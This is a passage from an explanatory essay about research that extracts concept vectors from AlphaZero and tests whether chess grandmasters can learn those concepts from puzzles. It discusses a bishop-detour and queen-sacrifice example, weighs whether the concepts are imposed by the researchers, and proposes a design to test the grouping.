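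In one of the puzzles the grandmasters learned from, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. This seemingly unproductive detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. For the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster went from none of four correct to two of four.

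Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both standard ideas in chess, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept, or why they form a distinct concept for AlphaZero. To describe the concept, they turned to labelled human concepts, which they hadn't used in the search. They linked the vector to these in a graph, where it was connected to space and to recapturing pieces.

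### Whether a new concept can be an imposition

The grandmaster study provides evidence against imposition that a probe for a known concept can't. Researchers who probe for king safety have chosen that concept in advance. In the grandmaster study, the researchers didn't know the ideas beforehand, and world champions missed most of the moves. If a vector were only an artefact of the optimisation, its prototypes would be an arbitrary collection of positions, and studying four of them shouldn't help anyone solve the next four. An improvement on new puzzles is hard to explain unless the grandmasters learned something that came from AlphaZero.

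The reply is strong with regard to AlphaZero's play. Its moves don't depend on any vector, and several struck the grandmasters as new or unnatural. Even if priming explains all of the improvement, the players still learned from AlphaZero rather than from a human definition. But AlphaZero's solutions would be instructive however the researchers had grouped the puzzles, so the improvement doesn't show that the groups correspond to concepts in the network. It also doesn't show that the grandmasters became stronger players, because the study measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected puzzles, not results in games.

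A small change to the design would test the grouping. Each grandmaster could solve puzzles for four concepts, see AlphaZero's solutions for only two of them, and then solve new puzzles for all four. General priming should raise scores for all four concepts about equally. If the vectors pick out real units of AlphaZero's knowledge, scores should rise more for the two concepts the grandmaster studied.
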